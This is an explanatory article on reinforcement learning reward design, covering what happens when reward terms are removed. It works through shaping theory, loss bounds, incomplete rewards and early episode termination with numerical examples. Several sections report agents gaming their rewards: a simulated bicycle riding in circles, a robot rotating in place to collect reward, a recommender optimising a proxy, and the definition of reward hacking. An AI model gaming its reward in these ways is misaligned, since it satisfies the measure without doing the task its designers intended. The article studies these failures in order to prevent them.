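# Effects of removing reward terms on exploration and behaviour in reinforcement learning

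## What is a reward term, and what does removing one change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximise its reward. The reward is a number calculated from a formula that the program's designers wrote. Most such formulas have several parts, called reward terms. For example, one term might add to the reward when the program finishes the job, another might subtract a little for every moment spent on it, and a third might subtract a lot for breaking something. Designers often delete or reweight these terms. The effects can be hard to predict, because a term helps define which behaviour is best and also affects what the program tries while it is learning.

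### An agent and its return

Suppose a small legged robot has to cross ten metres of floor to its charging dock. The agent is the program that chooses the robot's movements. The environment is everything the program cannot change at will, including the floor, the dock and the robot's own motors. At each time step, the agent reads the current state (joint angles, distance to the dock) and picks an action (a set of motor commands). The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. An episode is one run from the starting line. It terminates if the robot reaches the dock or falls over, and otherwise stops at a time limit of 300 steps.

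The agent's aim is to make the return as large as possible on average. The return is the total reward over an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 50 for reaching the dock adds about 34 to the return if the robot arrives on the 40th step and about 11 if it arrives on the 150th. Discounting therefore favours speed even without a reward term for it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the undiscounted sum is generally considered the correct way to state a task with episodes, but that nearly everyone discounts because it helps the learning methods. The sums below use γ = 1.

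### Terms and weights

Written out, the reward at each step is a weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each rᵢ measures one thing, and its weight wᵢ sets how much that thing counts. This form is less restrictive than it looks because, as MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, each component can itself be a complicated, nonlinear function of the state. The robot's reward has five terms, listed here with two other common kinds.

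| Kind of term | What it responds to | In the robot's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward | Finishing the task | +50 for reaching the dock |
| Progress reward | Getting closer to finishing | +3 per metre towards the dock |
| Step penalty | Every step, whatever happens | −0.2 per step |
| Crash penalty | A failure such as a fall | −60 for falling |
| Effort penalty | Energy, force or jerky movement | −0.1 per unit of energy |
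| Survival bonus | Every step on which the episode has not terminated | Not used |
| Exploration bonus | Reaching new or surprising states | Not used |

Reward functions used in practice look much like this but have more terms. *HLO-AMP* (2026), which trains robots to walk and handle objects, gives its task reward a weight of 10, adds a constant survival bonus of 5 per step to discourage early termination, and subtracts nine penalties. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) has no survival bonus and instead applies a penalty of 10 when an episode terminates before the end of the motion the robot is copying.

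A term's weight alone is a poor guide to how much the term matters. In *HLO-AMP*, the weight on joint torque is 20,000 times smaller than the weight on the task, but it multiplies the square of the torque, so a joint exerting 50 newton-metres would still reduce the reward by 1.25 per step. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023) sets the weights so that all terms have about the same magnitude, to keep such differences in units from deciding the outcome.

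Even a term's contribution to the return may not show how much it affects behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues define a component's influence in a given state as the distance between the actions the best policy would take there with and without that component. A reward of 100 at the start of every episode would dominate the robot's return but have no influence, since the robot gets it whatever it does. A term can also have little influence because a stronger one outweighs it. The robot's effort penalty favours a slow, low-effort shuffle, but the step penalty favours speed more strongly, so the robot might shuffle only once the step penalty is removed.

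Researchers also sort terms by purpose, but in different ways. Knox and colleagues separate the true reward, which measures outcomes people care about, from shaping, which gives the agent hints about how to achieve them. The effort penalty can then belong to the true reward (energy costs money), while the progress reward is shaping. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026) instead separates terms that help the agent learn the task, including shaping, from terms for how it performs the task, such as energy use and smoothness. Knox's division is more useful for thinking about removal. If a designer deletes a measure of something people care about, the reward no longer accounts for that outcome. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that is rewarded for progress but not for its passengers' experience, and so may learn to accelerate and brake harshly. Deleting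 a shaping term should, in principle, not change the goal.

### Setting a weight to zero

Removing a reward term means setting its weight to zero. The reward table in *HORIZON* (2026), a method for training walking robots, omits zero-weight terms because they add nothing to the return. Everything else stays the same, both in the reward formula and outside it. For example, an episode still ends when the robot falls, even if the crash penalty has been removed.

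Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change which policies are best. It multiplies every return by that number, so if the weights are doubled, a policy that beat another by 48 to 43 now beats it by 96 to 86. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) states this result formally. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, conclude that only the direction of the weight vector matters, so a designer with n weights has n − 1 real choices to make.

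Removing one term therefore raises the relative weight of all the others, even though their own weights are unchanged. *SUN* (2026), a system in which a language model sets the weights for robot training, makes this explicit by dividing the reward by the sum of the weights and instructing the model to tune relative ratios. Under that rule, three terms with weights 2, 1 and 1 have shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Removing the heaviest term raises the other two to 50 per cent each, while their ratio to each other stays the same.

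Scaling the reward preserves the ranking of policies but may still affect learning. MacGlashan and colleagues build on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that adds its own bonus for varied, unpredictable actions, and they treat that bonus as another component of the reward. Doubling the designer's weights without changing the bonus reduces the bonus's relative influence.

### The best policy and the policy found

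Suppose the robot could behave in four ways. It can walk, arriving every time after 150 steps and using 20 units of energy. It can run, which takes 40 steps and 40 units on average, but then it falls in one episode out of five and covers 9 metres on average. It can stumble, falling after 20 steps, 2 metres and 5 units of energy. Or it can stand still for all 300 steps. The average returns are simple arithmetic:

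| Policy | All five terms | No crash penalty | No effort penalty | No progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 48 | 48 | 50 | 18 |
| Run | 43 | 55 | 47 | 16 |
| Stumble | −58.5 | 1.5 | −58 | −64.5 |
| Stand still | −60 | −60 | −60 | −60 |

Removing the crash penalty changes the best policy from walking to running, because a robot that falls then loses only the rewards it would have gone on to collect. Walking remains the best policy if the effort penalty or the progress reward is removed instead.

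This arithmetic works because the average return of a fixed policy is a weighted sum, with one part for each term. MacGlashan and colleagues prove the same for the expected return after any given action, and use it to re-score a trained agent under new weights without retraining it. They also note that re-scoring the old policy does not predict the result of optimising the agent for the new weights. A retrained robot might settle on a policy that is not among the four in the table.

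Whether the policy the learner finds also changes is a separate question, because the learner has no such table and learns only from the consequences of its own actions. At the start its motor commands are close to random, so in most episodes it stumbles, and in a few it happens to stay put. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely. With all five terms in place, stumbling (−58.5) is slightly better than standing still (−60), and each extra metre raises the return, so the robot learns to keep moving. Without the progress reward, stumbling drops to −64.5, so the robot learns to stand still instead. From then on nearly all its experience is of standing still, and it never discovers that walking would bring a return of 18.

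Standing still is then a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a better one exists. Random exploration is unlikely to find the better policy. If only one of two possible moves keeps the robot upright at each step, a robot choosing at random will make 20 right moves in a row about once in a million attempts.

The same trap occurs in different settings. Freitag and colleagues describe agents that save energy by remaining stationary and never learn the task. Knox and colleagues discuss the concern that a large collision penalty will leave a self-driving car stuck in a policy of not moving, and they observe that the effect of a given penalty depends on how good the current policy is. The robot's crash penalty, for example, subtracts 60 per episode when the robot stumbles, 12 on average when it runs and nothing when it walks, so it is largest for a robot that has not yet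 learned anything.

The two questions can therefore have different answers for the same deletion. Without the progress reward, the best policy stays the same, but the robot may never find it. Without the crash penalty, the robot has much more reason to keep trying to move, because stumbling now earns over 60 points more than standing still, but the policy it is working towards falls in a fifth of its runs. Falling on the first step now loses only 0.2 points, which is how some agents come to end their episodes as early as they can. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) starts from the observation that many reward functions have the same best behaviour, but agents learn it faster from some than from others.

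### Comparing agents on a task metric

Researchers usually study a reward term with an ablation, in which they remove the term, train the agent again and compare the result with that of an agent trained on the full reward. Everything else should stay the same, including the discount factor, the termination rules and the length of training. Because training is partly random, a single pair of runs is weak evidence of the term's effect.

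Comparing the agents requires a common measure, because their own returns are calculated with different formulas. A difference between those returns mixes a change in behaviour with a change in scoring. Suppose the robot retrains without the crash penalty and learns to run. Its return rises from 48 to 55, while its rate of reaching the dock falls from 100 to 80 per cent. If someone instead deletes the progress reward from a robot that already walks, its return drops from 48 to 18 although it moves exactly as before.

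Researchers need a task metric, a measure of success that stays fixed while the reward terms change. For the robot, it could be the share of episodes in which it reaches the dock. Knox and colleagues observe that designers who revise a reward by trial and error typically judge the trained policies by another measure, either an explicit one or their own impression. Freitag and colleagues report success rates, and when they compare average rewards across agents trained with different weights, they recompute those rewards using one common weight.

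A single task metric can also miss things. Knox and colleagues criticise measures such as miles per collision because they cover the distance driven and one kind of bad event but omit the passengers' experience, fuel use and compliance with the law. If the robot loses its effort penalty, its energy use may double while its arrival rate stays at 100 per cent, and an evaluator would notice only by recording energy separately.

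### Removal before training and partway through

The effect also depends on when the term is removed. If the designer deletes the progress reward before training, the robot starts from random movements and probably ends up standing still. If they delete it once the robot can walk, the robot is likely to keep walking, because it already knows how and walking still earns 18, compared with −60 for standing still. Training finds a different policy in each case, even though the final reward function and the best policy are the same.

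Designers also keep the weight of a term low at first if it would get in the way of early learning. Freitag and colleagues write the reward as (1 − w) times the task terms plus w times the behaviour terms. They keep w at zero until progress on the task levels off and then raise it to its target. MacGlashan and colleagues train a simulated two-legged walker and raise the weight of its falling penalty from 0.01 to 1 during training. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the weight of a collision penalty in the same way, until it reaches the value the designer wants.

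Many agents keep running estimates of the return they expect from each action, and changing the reward partway through training leaves those estimates based on the old reward. Freitag and colleagues warn that an abrupt switch can shift the estimates so far that the policy becomes unstable. To prevent this, they store the task and behaviour rewards separately for every past step, so that the agent can re-score its old experience under the new weights. This works only with algorithms that can learn from data an earlier policy gathered.

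A learned behaviour can also persist after the term that produced it is removed. If the designer deletes the crash penalty after the robot has learned to walk, running becomes the better policy, scoring 55 to walking's 48. But if a gait halfway between walking and running scores below 48, the robot may keep walking.

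## When can a term be removed without changing the best behaviour?

Deleting the walking robot's progress reward left walking as the best policy, which was easy to check because the returns of all four policies were known. Designers rarely know the return of every policy, so they have to judge from a term's form or size whether deleting it would change which policy is best.

### Potential differences

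Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of reward term that designers can add or remove without changing which policies are best. They give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The designer may choose any numbers, though it helps to give higher ones to states nearer the goal. The term for moving from state s to state s′ is then:

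F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding up the term over an episode shows why it is harmless. After three steps, its discounted total is:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. An episode of N steps leaves γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and the agent does not choose that state. The term therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount.

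Klassen (2016) proves the result state by state in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The term lowers the expected return after any action in state s by Φ(s), whatever policy the agent follows afterwards. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so a nearly best policy also stays nearly best. This matters in practice because training seldom finds the best policy.

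The form is also necessary, in a limited sense. For any term that is not a potential difference, there is some task in which adding it makes the best policies worse under the original reward. A designer who knows nothing about the environment or the other reward terms can therefore rely only on potential differences. In a particular task, though, other terms can be harmless. For example, walking remains the robot's best policy without the effort penalty, even though the penalty is not a potential difference. A robot that walks in a circle ends up where it started but is still penalised for the energy it used.

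### Rewarded loops

With γ = 1, a potential difference sums to zero over any path that returns to its starting state. A term that sums to a positive total over some loop gives the agent a reason to keep repeating that loop.

Klassen's example is a corridor with four positions. Each move along it gives a reward of −1, and the step from the last position into the goal gives 100. Suppose a designer adds a reward of 3 for every move towards the goal but no penalty for moving away. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip adds 1 to the agent's total. Going straight to the goal gives 106. Without a time limit, an agent can exceed that by making 107 round trips and never reaching the goal.

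Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, and 9 for the goal, also add 3 to the reward for each forward move between positions, but they subtract 3 for each backward move. A round trip then has a total reward of −2, as it did without the added term. The term adds a total of 9 to the reward for every route from the first position to the goal, however often the agent doubles back.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into the problem when training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A penalty for falling was enough to teach balance. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), agents learning to balance fell about 500 times on average before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds. Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did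 not punish it for driving away. They report, in a passage quoted by Klassen, that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

An agent that is rewarded for riding a bicycle toward a distant goal, but not penalised for riding away, can collect reward by circling. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer to the goal on one half of each lap, and the agent loses no reward on the other half. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of shaping to terms that are not potential differences. Removing such a term can change the best policy, because circling earns no reward without the term for progress.

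### The last state of an episode

In a task that ends, the agent can influence which state it ends in, so the leftover γᴺΦ(s_N) may differ between policies. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example in which the guarantee fails. From a state with a potential of 0, an agent can leave by either of two exits:

| Exit | Reward | Potential | Reward plus shaping at γ = 0.99 |
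|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 990 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109.9 |

With the shaping term, the agent does best to take the exit that gives no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Nearly every γ used in practice is above this threshold.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops. The two exits then give rewards of 0 and 100, as they did originally. Dropping the shaping reward on the last step, as he suggested earlier, does not work because the same difference can arise between the states just before the exits. A state can keep its usual potential in episodes where the agent only passes through it. The rule also covers episodes that stop at a time limit.

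The walking robot's progress reward breaks this rule. Suppose it also subtracts 3 for every metre the robot moves away from the dock. The reward is then a difference in the potential Φ, which equals −3 times the remaining distance, so Φ is −30 at the starting line and 0 at the dock. A robot that falls after 2 metres ends its episode with a potential of −24, and one that stands still ends with −30. Setting the final potential to zero would add 24 and 30, respectively, to their rewards on the last step.

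| Policy | No progress reward | Progress reward as designed | Final potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 18 | 48 | 48 |
| Run | 16 | 43 | 46 |
| Stumble | −64.5 | −58.5 | −34.5 |
| Stand still | −60 | −60 | −30 |

The corrected term adds 30 to every policy's total reward, so removing it cannot change their order. However, the original progress reward got the untrained robot moving by making stumbling slightly better than standing still, and with the corrected term, standing still is better. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* found that terms that leave the best policy unchanged can still affect how fast agents learn it.

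Step penalties and survival bonuses can change the best policy in a task that ends. A constant reward of c per step can also be written as a potential difference when γ is below 1, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, but this potential fails the condition on the final state.

### A bound for other terms

If a term is not a potential difference, a bound on its size still gives a weaker guarantee. If the term F always lies between −ε and +ε, the magnitude of its discounted total is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ).

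Let π* be the best policy under the full reward and π₀ the best policy without F. Write J for a policy's average return under the full reward and J₀ for its average return without F. Then:

J(π₀) ≥ J₀(π₀) − ε/(1 − γ) ≥ J₀(π*) − ε/(1 − γ) ≥ J(π*) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

The middle step holds because π₀ is the best policy without F, and the other two steps use the limit on F's total. So a designer who deletes F and then finds the best policy for the remaining reward loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), measured by the full reward. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 20.

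A loss of 20 is large for a term that never exceeds 0.1. At the same discount factor, the robot's reward of 50 for reaching the dock on the 150th step is worth only about 11, so a robot that loses 20 might never reach the dock.

The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which F is +0.1 at every step under one policy and −0.1 at every step under the other. This can occur if an agent must choose between two rooms and stay there permanently, with F equal to 0.1 per step in the first and −0.1 in the second. If the remaining terms slightly favour the second room, deleting F lowers the agent's return, measured with F included, by just under 20. In most tasks, though, F takes similar values under both policies, so much of it cancels when their returns are compared. If F is purely a penalty, and so lies between −ε and 0, the bound halves to 10.

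Knowing both policies gives a tighter bound on the loss. π₀ earns at least as much reward as π* from the terms other than F, so the loss is at most the difference between F's totals under the two policies. For instance, deleting the robot's crash penalty changes the best policy from walking to running. The penalty averages 0 for walking and 12 for running, so the loss is at most 12. The actual loss is 5 (48 against 43). The general bound for an undiscounted episode of 300 steps is 2 × 60 × 300 = 36,000, because it covers the case of a fall at every step. However, a designer deciding whether to delete a term has usually trained only one of the two policies.

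A term that is small next to another reward can still change the best behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has an example in which reaching a final goal gives a large reward M but then keeps the agent in a low-reward state for a very long time. If the designer also rewards a stepping stone on the way to that goal, the agent can average M/20 per step by staying there, so it does better by never going on to the goal.

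### Leaving out something the designer values

The loss bound applies equally to terms that are hints and terms that measure something the designer cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the second case. In its model, the state of the world consists of several attributes, and the designer wants more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The agent's reward increases with some attributes and does not depend on the rest.

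They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the agent could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its reward, and get more reward.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If the reward covers only two of the attributes, such as revenue and engagement, total utility rises at first and then falls as the agent optimises the reward. The agent ends up with those two attributes at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with all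 four attributes at 5.

Whether that is worse than not using the agent depends on the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which optimising an incomplete reward eventually drives utility arbitrarily low. For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the state far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or bad. They show that this holds, under some technical assumptions, when further increases in each attribute add less and less utility relative to the resources they use. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

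Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. His example has two valuable, non-negative features, happiness x and beauty y. The feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the designer values x + y. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers the total value from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world started at (2, 2). The condition holds in both cases, so it does not guarantee harm unless the omitted feature can fall a long way.

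The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. For example, Neth passes x + y through a curve that flattens out at both ends. The resulting utility function doesn't meet the condition, but the agent still ends up in the same corner, far from the best state. Neth therefore looks for conditions that don't require utility to fall without limit.

These objections don't refute the result about omitted attributes, but that result also depends on the model, which assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees something the agent can use. This assumption fails for the walking robot. Deleting its effort penalty does not lead it to waste as much energy as possible, because its only faster option is running, which makes it fall. Before deleting a term for something valuable, a designer should ask what the agent could gain by sacrificing it.

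Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two ways of limiting the damage. If the agent can hold the omitted attributes constant, any gain in its reward is a real gain. Alternatively, the designer can keep updating the reward to cover whatever currently matters most relative to the resources it requires. That works if the agent does not waste resources and does not change the world too quickly between updates.

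Keeping every term doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour either if the weights are wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study rewards that increase with everything the designer values but trade those things off differently. They prove that for any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some reward of this kind leads the agent there, or as close as it can get. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some rewards that increase with both are highest where satisfaction is at its minimum. They show only that such rewards exist and leave open how likely training is to produce one. The theorem also allows any increasing function, a much broader class than weighted sums.

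### Rankings beyond the best policy

An agent may stop well short of the best policy, so a designer might want a stronger assurance that any improvement under the reduced reward is no worse under the full one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if one policy scores higher than another under one function but lower under the other, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists. Ties do not count, so the two functions can be unhackable even if the reduced reward gives equal value to policies that the full reward separates.

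Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a reward of 1 for each. If the robot either cleans a room or does not, and the designer deletes the kitchen's reward, the full and reduced rewards are unhackable, because cleaning one more of the remaining rooms adds 1 to the full reward, which makes up for a missed kitchen. If the designer also deletes the bedroom's reward, cleaning only the attic earns more of the reduced reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but half as much of the full reward. In this setting, a deletion is safe if the deleted rooms together are worth no more than the smallest gap between two different totals of the remaining reward.

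This guarantee no longer holds once the agent can act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two reward functions are unhackable over all policies, including random ones, then either they rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

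A policy's average return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights and later visits discounted. Policies can therefore be treated as points in a space, and each reward function as a direction in which return increases. If two reward functions point in different directions, a small change in policy can raise the return under one and lower it under the other. Such a change is possible when policies can choose actions at random, even if we consider only policies that are close to the best or almost free of randomness.

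The walking robot's effort penalty shows the effect. Deleting it leaves the order of the four original policies unchanged, but consider a robot that walks in 96 per cent of episodes and stands still in the rest:

| Policy | All five terms | No effort penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Walk in 96% of episodes, otherwise stand still | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| Run | 43 | 47 |

The mixture narrowly beats running under the full five-term reward, but running beats the mixture when the effort penalty is removed. This reversal makes the two rewards hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, even though walking is the best policy under both and switching from the mixture to running lowers the full reward by less than one point.

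For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that a reward function has a non-constant, unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies do not all lie on one line in the space of visit counts. The condition is needed because, with only two policies, a reward function can only prefer one, prefer the other or tie them. Skalse and colleagues also show that if all the policies have different returns, the reward has a simplification, meaning a non-constant reward that turns some preferences into ties and reverses none. These theorems guarantee that a safe reward exists, but not that deleting a particular term will produce one.

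Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts every reversal equally, even when the loss is small or the agent is unlikely to encounter either policy. They suggest ignoring reversals below some threshold, or weighting them by how likely training is to reach them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, and guarantees that the best policy under a repaired reward does at least as well under the true reward as a reference policy. Other policies may still be ranked wrongly.

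## Why do agents rush to end episodes, or refuse to end them?

A step penalty and a survival bonus each add a constant to the agent's reward on every step, whatever the agent does. The constant doesn't change which action gives the highest immediate reward. But in most tasks the agent's actions affect how many steps an episode lasts, and so how many times the agent receives the constant. As a result, a step penalty can make crashing the best policy, and a survival bonus can make it best never to finish.

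### What a constant adds to the return

Over an episode of T steps, a constant reward of c adds this much to the return:

S = c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c

Multiplying S by γ moves every item one place along. Subtracting the result from S cancels everything except the first item and one left over at the end, so S − γS = c − γᵀc. Dividing by 1 − γ gives:

S = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

Without discounting, the sum is cT. Either way, S moves further from zero as T grows, so a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one short episodes. With c = −1 and γ = 0.99, the constant lowers the return by about 14 over 15 steps, 63 over 100 steps and 100 if the episode never ends. Discounting weakens the effect for long episodes, so lasting 1,000 steps instead of 500 reduces the return by less than one more point.

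In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The same is true if all episodes have the same length. The constant can change the ranking only when some policies end their episodes sooner than others.

### A pit, a goal and a time limit

Suppose an agent starts 2 steps from a pit and 15 steps from a goal. Falling into the pit ends the episode with a penalty of 10, and reaching the goal ends it with a reward of 10. Each step has a penalty of 1, and the episode stops after 100 steps. Without discounting, the return is −2 − 10 = −12 for the pit, −15 + 10 = −5 for the goal, and −100 for idling until the time limit.

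| Reward | Pit | Goal | Idle | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | −12 | −5 | −100 | Goal |
| No crash penalty | −2 | −5 | −100 | Pit |
| No goal reward | −12 | −15 | −100 | Pit |
| No step penalty | −10 | 10 | 0 | Goal |
| +1 per step instead of −1 | −8 | 25 | 100 | Idle |

Deleting either the crash penalty or the goal reward makes the pit the best choice. If the designer deletes only the step penalty, the goal is still the best choice, but the agent gets the same return whether it arrives on the 15th step or the 99th. If the designer replaces the step penalty with a survival bonus of the same size, idling returns 75 points more than going straight to the goal. An agent that can keep track of time could do even better, with a return of 110, by waiting next to the goal and stepping into it on the 100th step.

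These reversals depend on the sizes of the terms. If each step costs c and there is no crash penalty, reaching the goal gives 10 − 15c and entering the pit gives −2c. The goal is better as long as c is below 10/13, or about 0.77. With a step penalty of 0.5, for example, a designer could delete the crash penalty and the goal would still be the best choice.

An agent can learn to jump into the pit even when reaching the goal would give a higher return, because at first it is bad at reaching the goal. Suppose it tries for the goal, succeeds with probability p and otherwise wanders until the time limit. With all the reward terms in place, its average return is −5p − 100(1 − p), or 95p − 100. This is higher than the −12 from the pit only if the agent succeeds more than about 93 per cent of the time. Its success rate may never rise that far, because an agent that jumps straight into the pit gets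 almost no practice at reaching the goal.

A shorter time limit reduces the penalty for a failed attempt. A limit of 30 steps lowers the threshold to 72 per cent, but it also gives the agent less time to find the goal by chance.

### The zero after the end

The agent in this example receives zero reward after its episode ends. If every further step would have given a reward of −1, zero is the best reward available rather than a neutral one.

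*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that an idealised agent called AIμ behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with zero reward, although the model doesn't explicitly assign death a reward of zero. AIμ knows the true probabilities of everything that can happen and always maximises its expected reward. Death is defined as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. In the model, the probabilities of the agent's possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of death.

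They prove that if rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death (Theorem 7). If rewards are bounded and always negative, it will take such an action whenever it has one (Theorem 8). The proofs compare each action with the value of certain death, which is zero. Some other action is worth more than zero when rewards are non-negative (they assume that at least one action has a non-zero value), and every other action is worth less than zero when rewards are negative.

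If rewards range from 0 to 1, subtracting 1 from each moves the range to −1 to 0 and turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. Shifting all rewards by a constant normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here the implicit zero reward after death does not shift with the others. If the designer made that reward explicit and subtracted 1 from it too, the agent would behave as before.

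Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became capable enough to be dangerous. They accept that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. The two theorems also assume an agent that already knows the risks. AIXI, which instead has to learn about its environment, only observes histories in which it survived, so it becomes increasingly confident that it will keep surviving. Simulated robots, however, restart after every fall, so their learning algorithms can record thousands of endings.

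Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value V(s) for each state s, which estimates the return from that state onwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′). Researchers call this bootstrapping because it builds one estimate on another. If the episode terminates at s′, the algorithm normally uses r alone, which amounts to setting V(s′) to zero.

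Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, tested how much this zero matters. He added a constant to the rewards of standard tasks to make them always positive or always negative, then trained 12 agents with different random seeds in each condition. When the task was to balance a double pendulum, agents trained with positive rewards reached an average return of 5,500.9, measured by the original reward, and those trained with negative rewards reached 35.6. With a second learning algorithm, the averages were 8,662.3 and 35.5.

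The effect was less consistent in a task where an arm reaches for a target. Agents did worse with positive rewards than with negative ones in one simulator (−12.0 against −8.6), but better in another (16.6 against 1.5). Kobayashi points out that positive rewards can also do harm by making a successful ending look worse than carrying on. He considers this the lesser problem, since the agent at least keeps exploring.

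### Early quitting in robot training

Early quitting is common enough in robotics that Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026), in *AGILE*, cover it in their practical advice on training humanoid robots in simulation. They look for an average episode length that collapses to almost zero. They call such an agent "suicidal" because it expects to lose more by continuing to collect negative rewards than by ending the episode. Walking robots are prone to this because their rewards include many penalties, such as those for effort and jerky movement, which an untrained robot incurs long before it can earn much for walking.

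Another case shows that removing a reward term can cause the problem. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal behind two pillars that it could not observe. The reward included a penalty that grew as the arm came within 8 centimetres of a pillar. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and agents trained without this proximity penalty came to collide in every episode. Hao then let episodes continue after a collision and subtracted 0.2 from the reward for every step the arm spent inside a pillar. With this change, agents trained without the proximity penalty collided in only about 6.5 per cent of episodes with pillars of the training size.

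Hao describes the collapse as a failure to learn and does not isolate its cause. In the final reward, the collision penalty of 0.2 equals the step penalty for just four steps, and the arm also loses reward at every step for its distance from the goal. If the preliminary runs used similar weights, colliding would have ended these losses for a small penalty. But a straight line from the start to any of the goals passes through at least one pillar, so an arm that headed straight for the goal would also have collided. The difference between the two set-ups suggests that ending the episode on collision made learning worse, though the comparison is not controlled.

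*Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation* looked directly at the penalty for ending an episode.

In that 2024 paper, a four-legged robot receives a 200-point penalty when it falls or lifts its legs above its body. Without this penalty, reinforcement learning could get stuck in a local optimum. With it, the robot performed the task better and more robustly. Removing the penalty made no difference to a second training method, which improves the policy by differentiating through the physics simulation, because the penalty is a fixed number and its derivative is zero.

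*Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) includes a survival bonus, which rewards the robot for staying in the episode, to stop it from seeking early termination at the start of training.

### Agents that avoid finishing

Agents can also avoid ending an episode when continuing lets them collect even a small positive reward. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), a robot has to move to a place from which it can inspect a target, and it earns a reward at each step for facing the right way. During training, it often rotated on the spot to collect this reward until time ran out, even though that carried the same penalty as a collision.

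Fear of a penalty is not required for a robot to stand still, but a costly ending does make standing still more attractive.

 

In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), robots trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tended to halt in front of an obstacle, which kept them from falling. To counter this, the paper added a reward for keeping the forward speed close to the commanded speed, so that halting would reduce the robot's reward.

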